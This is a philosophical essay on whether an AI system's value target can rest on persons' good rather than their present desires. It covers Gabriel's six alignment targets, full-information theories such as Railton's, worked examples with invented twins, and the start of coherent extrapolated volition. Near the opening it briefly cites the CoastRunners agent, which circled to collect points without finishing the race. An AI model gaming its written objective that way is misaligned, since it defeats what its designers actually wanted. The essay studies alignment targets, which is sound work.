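# Whether an AI's value target can be tied to persons without depending on their current desires

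## The question and the terms it needs

The value target of an AI system is whatever the system should promote or respect on people's behalf. Writers on AI have proposed quite different targets. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really desire. The Asilomar AI Principles, a later statement on how to develop AI well, refer to human values, and in 2018 Jan Leike and other machine-learning researchers asked how to build agents that act on a user's intentions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares these formulations and notes how much they differ. The same person can desire a cigarette, intend to give up smoking and value her health.

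A target is distinct from the evidence a system uses to learn about it and from the objective that engineers write down. Gabriel mentions an agent that played the racing game CoastRunners. The target was to finish the race, but the written objective was the score, and the agent learned to maximise it by going round in circles collecting points without ever finishing.

The most obvious candidate for an AI's value target is people's present desires, meaning everything they want now, consciously or not, before anyone corrects those desires. A system that served them would at least serve particular people, and its designers wouldn't need a theory of the good life. But what people want is often a poor guide to what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood and now has the chance to work outside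 the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no conception of either life, though leaving may well be better for him.

Wants can also come from outside and conflict with one another. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, becoming addicted would improve a person's life. Most people would prefer not to be addicted, and an addict who thinks about her life as a whole may share that preference even while reaching for the next dose. Hardship also shapes wants, though less noticeably. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities reconcile themselves to having little, so a system that served present desires would tend to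 give them the least.

Leaving persons out altogether looks no better. If a beautiful painting would have value even in a world with nobody to see it, a system pursuing such value could fill that world with paintings without improving anyone's life. So the problem is to tie the target to persons without making it depend on what they currently want. Some philosophers would correct people's desires, as full-information theories do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would extrapolate them, in a proposal he calls coherent extrapolated volition. Others look for things that are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

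### Six possible targets

Gabriel distinguishes six things that a system could align with, thinking mostly of one person and one system:

1. Instructions: the system does what she tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what she means it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers.
4. Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
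5. Interest or well-being: it does what is best for her, objectively speaking.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

He moves down the list because each item has a problem. Instructions fail when a system follows them too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for and his food turned to gold. A system that understood what Midas meant would have left the food alone, but people also intend foolish and harmful things, and a system that acts much faster than they do cannot wait for them to form an intention about every case.

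Revealed preferences, which welfare economists have studied at length, require no statement from the person. They are hard to infer, partly because many different reward functions (numerical descriptions of what someone is after) make the same behaviour optimal, a problem the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. A system therefore cannot infer what a person is after from her behaviour without contestable assumptions about how rational she is. Her choices in ordinary life also reveal little about what she would want in an emergency. Even a perfect inference would include her addictions, her malice towards other people and the low expectations she learned from hardship.

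Informed preferences remove mistakes of fact and reasoning, but nobody can observe them, so somebody has to correct the preferences that people actually show. Gabriel cites David Hume to argue that a fully informed person who reasons perfectly about means can still aim to harm herself. A well-being target addresses self-harm directly. It covers goods including health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. Researchers can gather data on what makes lives go well, though they cannot observe a person's interest itself.

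Gabriel objects to well-being as the target because morality includes more than a person's interests. For example, stealing may benefit someone who has no right to steal. A target also needs rules for weighing one person's interests against another's, and it may also need to account for the natural environment. These concerns lead him to the sixth option, and then to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

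That last step, deciding how a system should weigh one person's good against another's, is a matter of justice and belongs to a different inquiry. The earlier question is what a person's good is and what makes it hers, and Gabriel leaves this fairly open. He finds the disagreement about well-being relatively narrow, and he may be right about the items on the list, since few people would strike out health or friendship. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being separates two questions for a theory of well-being: which things make up a person's well-being, and why those things are good for her. One philosopher can put friendship on the list because people enjoy it, another because they want it, and a third because it perfects human nature. They agree on the list, but their reasons lead to different conclusions about what happens to the target when a person's wants change.

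### Good, good for, and good from a standpoint

A thing has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake and not as a means. Medicine is good because it restores health. If a speaker is then asked what is good about health and can only reply that it is just a good way to be, the speaker takes health to be intrinsically good.

Even then the reply is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with John, a healthy villain. John's health is good for him, and not merely as a means to something else. Someone could accept that and still deny that it is a good thing that such a man is thriving. They would be granting that his health has relational value, meaning that it is good for someone, but denying that it has absolute value, meaning that it is good without qualification and for nobody in particular. Some philosophers reserve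 "intrinsic" for absolute value, but here it covers both kinds.

The word "intrinsic" can also mislead by suggesting that the value must lie wholly inside the thing. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reports the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which she thinks can be good for its own sake because of the role it plays in people's lives. Her critics reply that the value belongs to the fact that the pan plays this role, not to the pan itself. On either view, a thing can matter for its own sake and still owe its value to its relations with particular people, so an intrinsic good can depend on who the person is.

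Three further terms, "relational", "relative" and "subjective", are often confused. "Lettuce is good for Jack" is a relational claim because it names a beneficiary. If it is true, it is true no matter who says it. A relative claim is true only from a particular standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives the example of two men, Franz and Jens. Some moral philosophers hold that an outcome in which Franz commits a murder is worse relative to Franz than one in which Jens does, and that the reverse is true relative to Jens. This ranking does not depend on who gains or loses. If Franz grew rich by his crime, the outcome would be good for him but still worse relative to him. Philosophers dispute whether relative value exists.

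A value is subjective when someone's attitudes make it a value. The relevant attitudes are pro-attitudes, such as desiring, liking, valuing and caring. Subjectivism about a person's good is the view that things are good for her because of her pro-attitudes. Objectivism is the view that some things are good for her independently of those attitudes.

Something can be good for a person without being good because she favours it. Vitamins are good for a child who hates the taste, and light is good for a plant, which favours nothing. Peter Railton defends values that a Metapsychology review of his *Facts, Values, and Norms* describes as "objective although relational". But a value can also be relational, relative and subjective at once. Fritzson (2018), in *Subjectivism and Relational Good*, proposes that a thing is good for someone when somebody actually favours it for that person's sake, and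 that it is then good for her relative to whoever favours it. On this account, the value is relational because it has a beneficiary, relative because it holds from the favouring person's standpoint, and subjective because an attitude, not necessarily the beneficiary's own, creates it.

So by these definitions, a target can consist of what is good for a person without depending on her desires. Definitions cannot settle the harder question of whether a convincing account of "good for" can avoid relying on anyone's attitudes.

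### What desires can do in a target

Suppose a woman wants to play the violin, and a system's target for her includes her playing it. Her desire could be what makes playing good for her, so that the desire constitutes the target. It could instead be evidence that playing is good for her, since she knows herself fairly well and people tend to want things that suit them. Or living by her own choices could itself be one of the goods in her life, along with friendship and health, so that playing matters partly because she has chosen it.

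The encyclopedia entry on well-being distinguishes sharply between desires that constitute a person's good and desires that are evidence of it. Suppose someone does not want to play but would want to if she knew more. According to the entry, a genuine desire theory implies that playing would not benefit her now, because it would satisfy no desire that she has. Anyone who says it would benefit her, the entry claims, holds an objective list theory "with a desire-based epistemology", in which the hypothetical desire only helps us find out what is on the list. Full-information theorists would reject this description, since they think that what she would want under the right conditions determines what is good for her. The entry accepts that a metaethical theory of that kind is possible but favors reserving the name "desire theory" for theories about actual desires. The dispute is partly about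 labels, but the two sides also disagree about whether better-informed desires create a person's good or track something that was already there.

The same entry gives a reason to doubt that satisfying desires makes anything good. People want to write a great novel because they already think it would be a fine thing to do, so their desire is not what makes it seem fine to them. Aristotle likewise wrote that desire follows opinion. This seems right for ambitions, but it fits a liking for pistachio ice cream much less well, since that liking does not appear to rest on an earlier opinion that pistachio is good. Desires may constitute some parts of a person's good and be evidence for others, so a target that treats all desires alike will probably be wrong in some cases.

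Hybrid theories treat desire or enjoyment as a condition of a benefit, but not as its whole source. On these views, friendship or knowledge benefits a person for reasons independent of her wants, but only if she also enjoys it or wants it.

The differences matter in practice once a system can influence what people want. If desires constitute the target, a system that persuades a violinist to want an office job has made the job good for her. If desires are evidence of the target, the system has made that evidence less reliable without changing what is good for her.

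### A violinist and two twins

A little notation makes it easier to keep track of what a target depends on. Write

T = F(d, c, h, w)

where T is the target for one person and d is her present desires. Her constitution, c, is her body, her capacities and her standing dispositions to respond to things. The letter h stands for her history and relationships, and w for her surroundings. F is the theory that turns these facts into a target. In a present-desire theory, d does nearly all the work, and w only settles which options would satisfy the desires.

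Two comparisons show which facts a target uses. The desire-swap test changes only the present desires, from d to d′, and compares F(d, c, h, w) with F(d′, c, h, w). The person-swap test keeps the desires and changes other facts about the person, for example by comparing F(d, c, h, w) with F(d, c′, h, w). Both tests are aids to explanation, not established criteria for a good theory. A philosopher who thinks that a person's good should follow her wants will accept a target that changes in a desire swap.

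Ana, a former professional violinist, can take a quiet office job or return to music. She rates her desire for the job at 8 out of 10 and for music at 2. Her twin Bea has the same constitution, past and surroundings, but rates the job at 2 and music at 8. Cleo gives the same ratings as Ana. Her career was also like Ana's until an illness took away her sense of pitch and the use of two fingers, leaving her with no musical capacity.

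Each option also has an invented capacity score for how far it would use a woman's abilities and how warmly she would respond to it once she was doing it. The job scores 5 for all three women, while music scores 9 for Ana and Bea and 1 for Cleo. The table gives the results for four simple versions of F, with the job's score before music's.

| How F scores an option | Ana | Bea | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
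| Present desire only | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 8 / 2 |
| Capacity only | 5 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 1 |
| Average of desire and capacity | 6.5 / 5.5 | 3.5 / 8.5 | 6.5 / 1.5 |
| Capacity, plus 3 for the option she wants more | 8 / 9 | 5 / 12 | 8 / 1 |

The desire-only target changes completely between Ana and Bea but stays the same between Ana and Cleo. The capacity-only target does the reverse. In the averaged version, the office job wins for both Ana and Cleo, but music drops from 5.5 for Ana to 1.5 for Cleo, so it is useful to compare whole targets and not just the winning options. The last row represents a theory that treats living by one's own choice as one good among others, and there music wins for both Ana and Bea, by 1 point for Ana and 7 for Bea. This target changes when desires are swapped, even though an objectivist could accept it. A change in the test shows that desires affect the target,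 but not what role they play.

Of the targets Gabriel lists, instructions, intentions and revealed preferences all change with d, though sometimes after a delay, because Bea will soon ask for, plan and choose different things from Ana. Informed preferences may or may not change with d, because better information might bring the twins' wants together or leave them as far apart as before.

A capacity score of 9 means that Ana would play well and respond strongly to music, but it doesn't show that music would be better for her, because people can be very good at things that do them no good. We also can't tell from the swaps whose good a target is. A system whose only aim was more fine music in the world would send Ana and Bea back to the violin and leave Cleo at her desk, exactly as in the capacity-only row, yet it would value Ana only as a source of music. Conversely, freedom from severe pain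 is good for Ana, Bea and Cleo, so that part of a target may stay the same through both swaps even though it is relational.

### Why desires and constitution do not vary freely

Bea is a stranger figure than Cleo. She has Ana's ear, Ana's temperament and Ana's years with the instrument, and she wants the opposite. Something must have made the difference. Wants have causes, and most of the causes lie in a person's constitution, history and surroundings, which suggests a second function:

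d = G(c, h, w)

If G fixed Ana's desires completely, anyone who matched her in c, h and w would also match her in d, so the desire swap would be impossible. Cleo would still be possible, because different constitutions can lead to the same ranking. For example, Ana may turn down music because it wore her out, while Cleo may turn it down because she can no longer play.

One reply is that c covers capacities and standing dispositions but not the passing state of a person's body and mind. Bea may have heard a wonderful concert last night or woken in a different mood. Either can raise a want from 2 to 8 without changing her ear for music or her temperament, although the concert also adds a line to h. This reply works well enough for passing wants, and the desire swap then means changing the wants and as little else as possible.

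One way to test whether an AI's value target depends on a person's current desires is to reverse a desire, keep her constitution fixed, and see whether the target changes. This test works badly for deep and lasting wants. Suppose Ana has cared about her brother for forty years. Her caring is a present desire, but it is also one of the standing dispositions that make up her constitution, so reversing the desire would change her constitution too. If the target then changed, it would be unclear which of the two changes was responsible.

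Ana's dispositions probably include a readiness to want to play again after a year's rest, or on hearing an orchestra tune up. A target that counts this readiness doesn't depend on her current desires, but it still depends on desire. Railton's theory raises the same issue. As Metapsychology's reviewer explains it, what is good for a person corresponds to what a fully informed version of her would want for her actual self, and facts about the actual person's dispositions determine what that version would want. Railton treats those facts as the basis of her good. Her good can then look like something that belongs to her and persists when she changes her mind, or like her desires restated as dispositions.

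Why a disposition matters affects whether a target based on it is independent of desires. Ana's sense of pitch is not a desire in any form, and if using it is good for her, that may be true whatever she would come to want. Her readiness to long for the stage, however, is a disposition to desire. The capacity score of 9 combines the two, so anyone who wants a target independent of all desires, not just current ones, has to separate them.

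## Idealised preferences

An idealised preference is what a person would want, or would want herself to want, under better conditions than her actual ones. The usual condition is full information. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, opens with three examples of why information seems to matter so much. However thirsty he was, he would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney, not the accused. His wish to give up philosophy to become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Each time, the later desire looks like an improvement, and the new information seems to be the reason.

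Full-information theories base a person's good on what she would want if she knew the facts. They are attractive because they try to accommodate two ideas. The first is that what is good for a person should have some connection with what motivates her, and a desire she would have after learning the facts still seems to be hers. The second is that information gives a desire an authority that a desire based on a mistake lacks. A present-desire theory keeps the connection with motivation but gives mistaken desires as much weight as any others.

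Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire the approach. To test which of two things does more for a person's well-being, Mill asked which one she prefers for its own sake when she is fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick later required a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the thing would be like. More recently, Richard Brandt wrote of "rational desire", and David Lewis asked for completely accurate powers of imagination but not for knowledge of every fact. Peter Railton's version is the most useful here, because he tries to say which facts about a person an idealised preference rests on.

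### From a craving to an interest

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, begins with a person's wants, conscious or unconscious, which he calls subjective interests. He compares them to tastes. Sugar is sweet to someone because it ordinarily produces a certain sensation in her, and it does so because of facts about her, the sugar and the surroundings. Similarly, she wants something because facts about her, the thing and the setting make it attract her. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis of the desire.

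So even a passing craving has an objective basis. But that basis is not an adequate account of a person's good, because her make-up can lead her to want things that she would wish she had never sought if she had known more about them. To correct for this, Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning about means, and complete knowledge of the laws of nature and of his own body, mind, capacities, circumstances and history. The result is A+, whom other writers call the ideal advisor.

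What A+ wants for himself does not determine what is good for A. A+ has no wish for more information, since he already has all there is, but A might need more. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving hard theorems. That self's desire to tackle another theorem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good. Railton therefore asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

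His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Plenty of clear liquid would soon improve his condition and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear liquids and what would happen if he went without them. Lonnie-Plus might therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to drink them as if he did.

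Railton defines something as non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A's, where his objective interests are the ones that A+'s wishes for him reflect. "Non-morally good" here means beneficial to A, as distinct from morally right. In a note, Railton adds that a thing is good for A at a certain time if the reduction basis of the interest exists at that time. A+'s wishes also rank A's possible interests, so A's actual wants can be closer to or further from what is best for him. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, A has several equally good options.

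Something is intrinsically good for A when it is in A's objective interest without reference to any of A's other objective interests. Clear liquids do not qualify, since Lonnie needs them only to recover. Railton does not assume that everyone has the same intrinsic interests, although he expects people with similar reduction bases to have similar ones. He also accepts that some people's interests may be unpleasant, and that cruelty could turn out to be essential to someone's flourishing. He would rather call cruelty morally bad than deny on principle that it could be good for anyone. A value target consisting only of people's objective interests could therefore include cruelty, and rules against it would need a separate source.

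### What makes the advice true

On Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the reduction basis, which is the set of facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances, including his existing tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of dehydration and the drinks he can get. These facts give Lonnie an objective interest in clear liquids. That interest explains why his advisor, Lonnie-Plus, wants him to have them, not the other way round.

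Railton compares an ideal advisor to an ideally informed person judging how fast a uranium sample will decay. If the state of the sample and the laws of quantum mechanics give a certain rate of decay a probability of one in five, she would also put it at one in five. The physics explains her judgement, not the reverse. Likewise, an ideal advisor reports an interest that he did not create. Railton suggests that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, together with the facts about the person being advised, would let philosophers drop the imaginary advisor.

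The analogy with physics is weaker than it looks. Physicists can describe radioactive decay without mentioning anybody's judgement, but Railton identifies the reduction basis as the facts that A+ would use in deciding what to want for A. The basis includes Lonnie's dehydration because Lonnie-Plus would care about it. Without a connection to somebody's desires, Lonnie's dehydration is only a medical fact, and nothing yet makes it bad for him. Railton can reply that Lonnie's disposition to want certain things once he is informed is itself a natural fact about him. That seems right, but it means that the reduction basis is independent of people's opinions but not of desire.

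The target does not depend on Lonnie's present craving for milk, as Railton's comparison with another traveller shows. Tad is in the same straits as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton uses the pair to show that objective interests explain outcomes. Both men acted on their wants, but Tad's wants matched his interests better, whether because he knew about dehydration or because he was lucky. Lonnie would feel no better if he merely believed that his craving matched his interests. The comparison is also close to a desire-swap test, because the two men want different drinks but the same drink is good for both.

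Lonnie's other present desires may still affect what Lonnie-Plus wants for him, in two ways. First, Lonnie-Plus considers Lonnie's tastes as well as the state of his stomach, because swallowing something distasteful is unpleasant. An objectivist could allow for that too. But Lonnie's desires also shape Lonnie-Plus himself. Information and faultless reasoning about means do not give anyone ends to pursue, so Lonnie-Plus has to start from Lonnie's ends, as altered by whatever he has learned. He wants Lonnie to recover because Lonnie already minds being ill. This dependence hardly matters in a case of dehydration, since almost everyone minds being ill, but it could matter a great deal when the choice is between two careers.

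### Comparing whole lives

To advise someone on a career, the advisor has to know what each career would be like for her. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all the lives open to a person, including the point of view she would have from within each one. Shemmer summarises an objection that Rosati and Sobel both made in the 1990s. Being fully informed about an event means knowing how it would feel to each person she could have become by living a different life. To decide which life is best, she would then have to occupy all these points of view at once, but some of them exclude others.

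Sobel's example from that time was a first kiss. As Sobel recalls it, nobody could accurately learn what all her possible first kisses would be like by experiencing them, because after several she would no longer experience the next one as someone who had never kissed anyone.

Railton saw part of the difficulty. Most people would agree about what Lonnie would want if he learned the consequences of drinking milk, and Railton suggests that a long sequence of such limited changes might lead to A+. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes does not affect the result, which he calls a big "if". With kisses, the order plainly does matter. A defender could answer that A+ has unlimited imagination and does not need to live through anything. Lewis's version, which relies on imagination, may be better able to give this answer than one that requires experience. But removing a person's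 limits could also alter how she values things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's earlier argument that the limitations that full information removes partly shape people's capacity to value as they do. For instance, someone who already knew how each of her friendships would end might be unable to care about a new friend in the ordinary way.

This objection barely affects Lonnie-Plus, who only has to compare a few drinks. Ana's choice is harder. She knows from experience what a musician's life is like but has never been an office worker, and years in either job would change the person comparing them. Sobel concedes that full-information theories would be in trouble if no intelligible idealisation could supply the forecast, though he still thinks that informed desires give the most plausible account of well-being available. The objection seems strongest against a single ranking of every life a person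 could lead. A target could instead compare only the available options, but then its result for Ana might depend on which options those were.

### Listening to the advisor

Even if the forecast is possible and Ana-Plus recommends music, Ana may wonder why she should take any notice. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper. According to Shemmer, Rosati takes this to mean that learning what the advisor wants should have some pull on the actual person. But it may have none, because the person can say that someone with such different knowledge and experience isn't really her. Rosati also worries that so much new information could give the advisor repugnant character traits.

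Rosati doesn't think the first of these points is decisive. She allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that the advisor's standpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person look for advice. That brings the actual person's concerns back in, since they determine whose advice counts. Beaulieu (1997) also brings in the actual person's attitudes when he answers another of Rosati's arguments. Rosati holds that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivational system and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be, because her ideals may conflict with that system. Beaulieu replies that the person's ideals are part of the system. His reply makes the theory more believable as an account of how people think about their lives, but it also adds to the present attitudes from which the idealisation starts.

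Shemmer worries instead about the standards that A+ uses. If A+ wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, the sensible conclusion is that A+ has a perverse desire to see A suffer. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would rule this out, but being benevolent towards someone means intending to promote his well-being, which is what philosophers were trying to define.

Railton's wording offers a partial answer. He asks what A+ would want if A+ were in A's position. A+ would then have to live with the consequences, so he would need only ordinary concern for himself. But Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has as A+. He treats this as a measurement problem, since giving someone the information needed to identify his interests may alter the psychology in question.

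The problem is sharpest when information permits a change of outlook without requiring it. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes such a change, a religious conversion, and now wants his actual self to convert too. The actual self could reasonably refuse, even after hearing what his informed self wants. Shemmer concludes that when the evidence doesn't compel the informed self's choice, the informed self can't justifiably want the actual self to do something that would be unreasonable for him to do. He thinks this is the most coherent reading of Railton's theory, though he argues that it too departs from ordinary ideas of well-being. This reading also gives the person's present outlook a kind of veto over what his informed self can justifiably want for him.

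### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch questions the whole procedure in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, which Sobel summarises and answers. Someone who tells the time by her watch has good reason to keep its batteries charged, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and new batteries would improve nothing. Correcting desires likewise makes sense if they are supposed to track a good that exists independently of them. Enoch can't see why a subjectivist, who thinks desires make things good, should correct them at all.

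Subjectivists might say that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but many other theories could give the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Lewis had pointed out that people already trust their desires more when they can vividly imagine what they are choosing. Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of them. He makes an exception for theories that openly revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many of the best-known full-information theories do this.

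Sobel agrees that idealisation needs some fact to get right, but he says that fact is what an option would really be like, which is not in itself a fact about value. He compares idealisation to a careful ice-cream tasting, whose organisers might have people cleanse their palates, make sure everyone is equally hungry and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions ensure that the tasters respond to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used earlier, without assuming that there is a flavour they ought to prefer.

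He argues that a desire formed without accurate information is in a sense not a desire for its actual object. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. So a subjectivist who thinks that a person benefits from getting what she wants has reason, on his own view, to ask whether she wants the thing as it really is.

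Sobel's reply works well for desires that rest on a mistake, but it is less convincing when the person lacks the desire altogether. He also wants to say that pineapple would be good for someone who has never tried it, has no desire for it and would love it. She has no misdirected desire to correct, only a disposition to enjoy pineapple. Sobel answers that the pineapple suits her because it would appeal to her as she actually is, and that a good need not feel alien merely because she didn't know she would like it. That is plausible, but the explanation now relies on her dispositions, because her present desires can't supply it.

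Some philosophers in the tradition of Hume hold that no principle of reason governs what people desire, yet deny that misinformed desires give people reasons. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, argues that this denial depends on such a principle, a requirement that desires be feasible. If Jian is right, even a modest correction of someone's desires relies on a standard that she did not choose.

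### A music festival nearby

Most of the examples so far concern means. Lonnie wants to feel better but is wrong about how to do it, so information can correct his mistake without changing his ends. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers ends. David, another miserable traveller, wants to turn on the radio, although it has only boring news, because he does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang supposes that listening to music is intrinsically good for David, so an idealised David would want the actual David to go. But music isn't good for everyone, so something must explain why the idealised David would want it for him.

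Zhuang argues that every available explanation fails:

- Perhaps observers simply can't tell what the advisor would want. The theory then rests on personal desires that it has not explained, and Zhuang suspects a circle in which what is good for David depends on what David thinks is good for him.
- Perhaps they can tell because David is already a music fan. His good then depends on his present state of mind, and the explanation misses people who have never heard music but would love it.
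- Perhaps they can tell because he would become a fan once he was informed. That gives no reason to go to the actual David, who may feel nothing for music now.

Railton has replies to all of these objections. The facts about David could determine what his advisor would want even if no observer could work it out, just as they could determine what David will dream tonight. Zhuang anticipates this and says that the personal desires remain unexplained, but a fact can lack an explanation without being circular. Railton claimed that a person's good is independent of whether anyone thinks it exists, not that it is independent of her mind. David's fondness for music is a natural fact even though it is a fact about his mind. And if David wouldn't enjoy the festival, his advisor would know that too and would presumably let him stay at home.

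However, Zhuang's argument exposes a gap in a value target that is supposed to be independent of present desires. If music is good for David because he already loves it, the target depends on his present desires. If it is good for him because he could come to love it, we need to explain why this capacity makes music good for him when he could probably also come to love gambling. Railton would let the advisor decide which of David's capacities are worth developing, but the advisor would decide using ends that started out as David's.

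### Too many ideal selves

It is also unclear which advisor to ask, because Ana could learn everything about both careers and still end up with different wants depending on the order in which she learned it. If she starts with a violinist's memoir, she may read everything afterwards with the concert hall in mind. If she starts with a month in the office, she may come to think of evenings free from practice as normal. The facts alone also don't tell her how much an old loyalty to music should weigh against a wish for a quiet life.

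Somebody therefore has to choose a procedure. A subjectivist can't choose the one that best identifies Ana's good, since the outcome is supposed to determine what her good is. The choice could follow her present views about how to reflect, but those may conflict or be mistaken, and it is hard to see why they should be exempt from correction when her other attitudes are not. Following the views she would have after idealisation is circular, because she would need a procedure to arrive at them. A person can also easily come to approve of the bad procedure that shaped her. If a clever persuader made Ana devoted to office work, she might well say afterwards that he had helped her see more clearly. The same question arises for coherent extrapolated volition, even for a single person.

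The indeterminacy may be limited. Nearly every informed version of Ana would presumably want her to avoid severe pain and loneliness, and a target can be definite about these while leaving her choice of career open. Different procedures might also give more similar results than we would expect from their descriptions, though nobody has shown that they do.

Even a perfectly good procedure would leave another problem. Suppose Ana becomes Ana-Plus and asks herself what she should want. According to the theory, she should want whatever she would want with full information, which she now has. A clear desire may arise and settle the matter. But if she is torn, she has nothing left to find out and can only decide. The good of anyone in that position is partly something they create, and Ana could not settle the question by treating hers as a hidden fact about herself.

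Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that idealisation produces too many ideal selves to tell an ordinary person what to do. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work and cares deeply about the environment. Informed versions of Greenie include a conservationist, a climate scientist and a green-technology investor, but also an eco-terrorist who would horrify the conservationist. Choosing the ideal self most like the actual Greenie would not solve the problem, because the reason for idealising was that the actual Greenie may be badly wrong. The ideal selves could vote, and with a suitable voting rule they might agree, but Greenie would rarely know the result and might not feel inclined to follow it.

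Horne's solution is that Greenie should do what her chosen ideal self would want her to do. Her chosen ideal self is the one she would choose to be if she were aware of them all. This resembles a trusteeship, in which the actual person appoints a trustee who acts on a considered view of her interests instead of taking instructions from her. Horne leaves the choice entirely to Greenie because every ideal self is already informed and coherent, so she cannot choose irrationally.

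Present desires still matter on this approach, but less. They can't restore an option that depends on a factual mistake, because no ideal self would recommend it. Nor does the actual person have to choose the ideal self who shares her current plans. Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and suddenly feel that this is what she was looking for all along. But she judges the candidates by her present attitudes, and someone with different attitudes could appoint a different ideal self as trustee. That seems a reasonable way to leave people in charge of their own lives, but it doesn't make the target independent of what they currently want when their ideal selves disagree.

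### Ana, Bea and Cleo with full information

The three women show how much depends on whether present desires survive idealisation. Let s be the share of a woman's original desire that survives full information. If s is 1, she goes on wanting exactly what she wanted before. If s is 0, her original desire has no influence and her wants simply match the invented capacity scores. In between,

informed desire = s × present desire + (1 − s) × capacity score

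When s is 0, 0.5 or 1, the formula gives the capacity-only, averaged and desire-only scores from the earlier table. Three other values of s give the scores below, again with the office job before music.

| Share of the original desire that survives | Ana | Bea | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.75 / 7.25 | 4.25 / 8.75 | 5.75 / 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 6.2 / 6.2 | 3.8 / 8.6 | 6.2 / 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 7.25 / 3.75 | 2.75 / 8.25 | 7.25 / 1.75 |

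In the desire-swap test, Bea's advisor recommends music at every value of s. Ana's advisor recommends music when s is below 0.4 and the office job, her original preference, when s is above 0.4. At 0.4, both options score 6.2. Below 0.4, the swap therefore doesn't change the recommendation, although it still changes the scores unless s is 0. In the person-swap test, Ana's and Cleo's scores differ whenever s is less than 1, so an idealised target usually depends on facts about the person other than her current desires.

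Railton gives one reason to expect s to be low. People who want very different things, such as different careers, usually also have different beliefs, and their desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. Ana-Plus and Bea-Plus would agree about practically everything, so perhaps they would want much the same things too. Railton calls the assumption behind this another big "if", and some of the influence may run from desires to beliefs, since people who want to be violinists tend to learn about violins. Ana's low rating for music also isn't obviously due to ignorance, since she has already had the career. If she turned against it because it wore her out, with full information she might remember why she stopped.

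## Coherent extrapolated volition

Ana-Plus can advise Ana, but a powerful AI system would affect everyone, and billions of ideal advisors would give it conflicting advice. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that such a system should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and only where those wants agree. He hoped to help build such a system, so he needed a question that a machine could investigate, which an instruction to do whatever is good would not have provided.

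### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky's simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Asking for A is his decision. There is still a sense in which he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in that sense his volition. Nobody can observe a volition directly. A system would have to build a model of Fred's mind, alter the model in specified ways and predict what the altered Fred would want. Yudkowsky describes four main changes:

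- Fred knows more. He learns which box holds the diamond, and his request changes.
- He thinks faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler method after another week's thought.
- He becomes more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of his volition.
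- He grows up further together with other people. The system models how people argue with and influence one another, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

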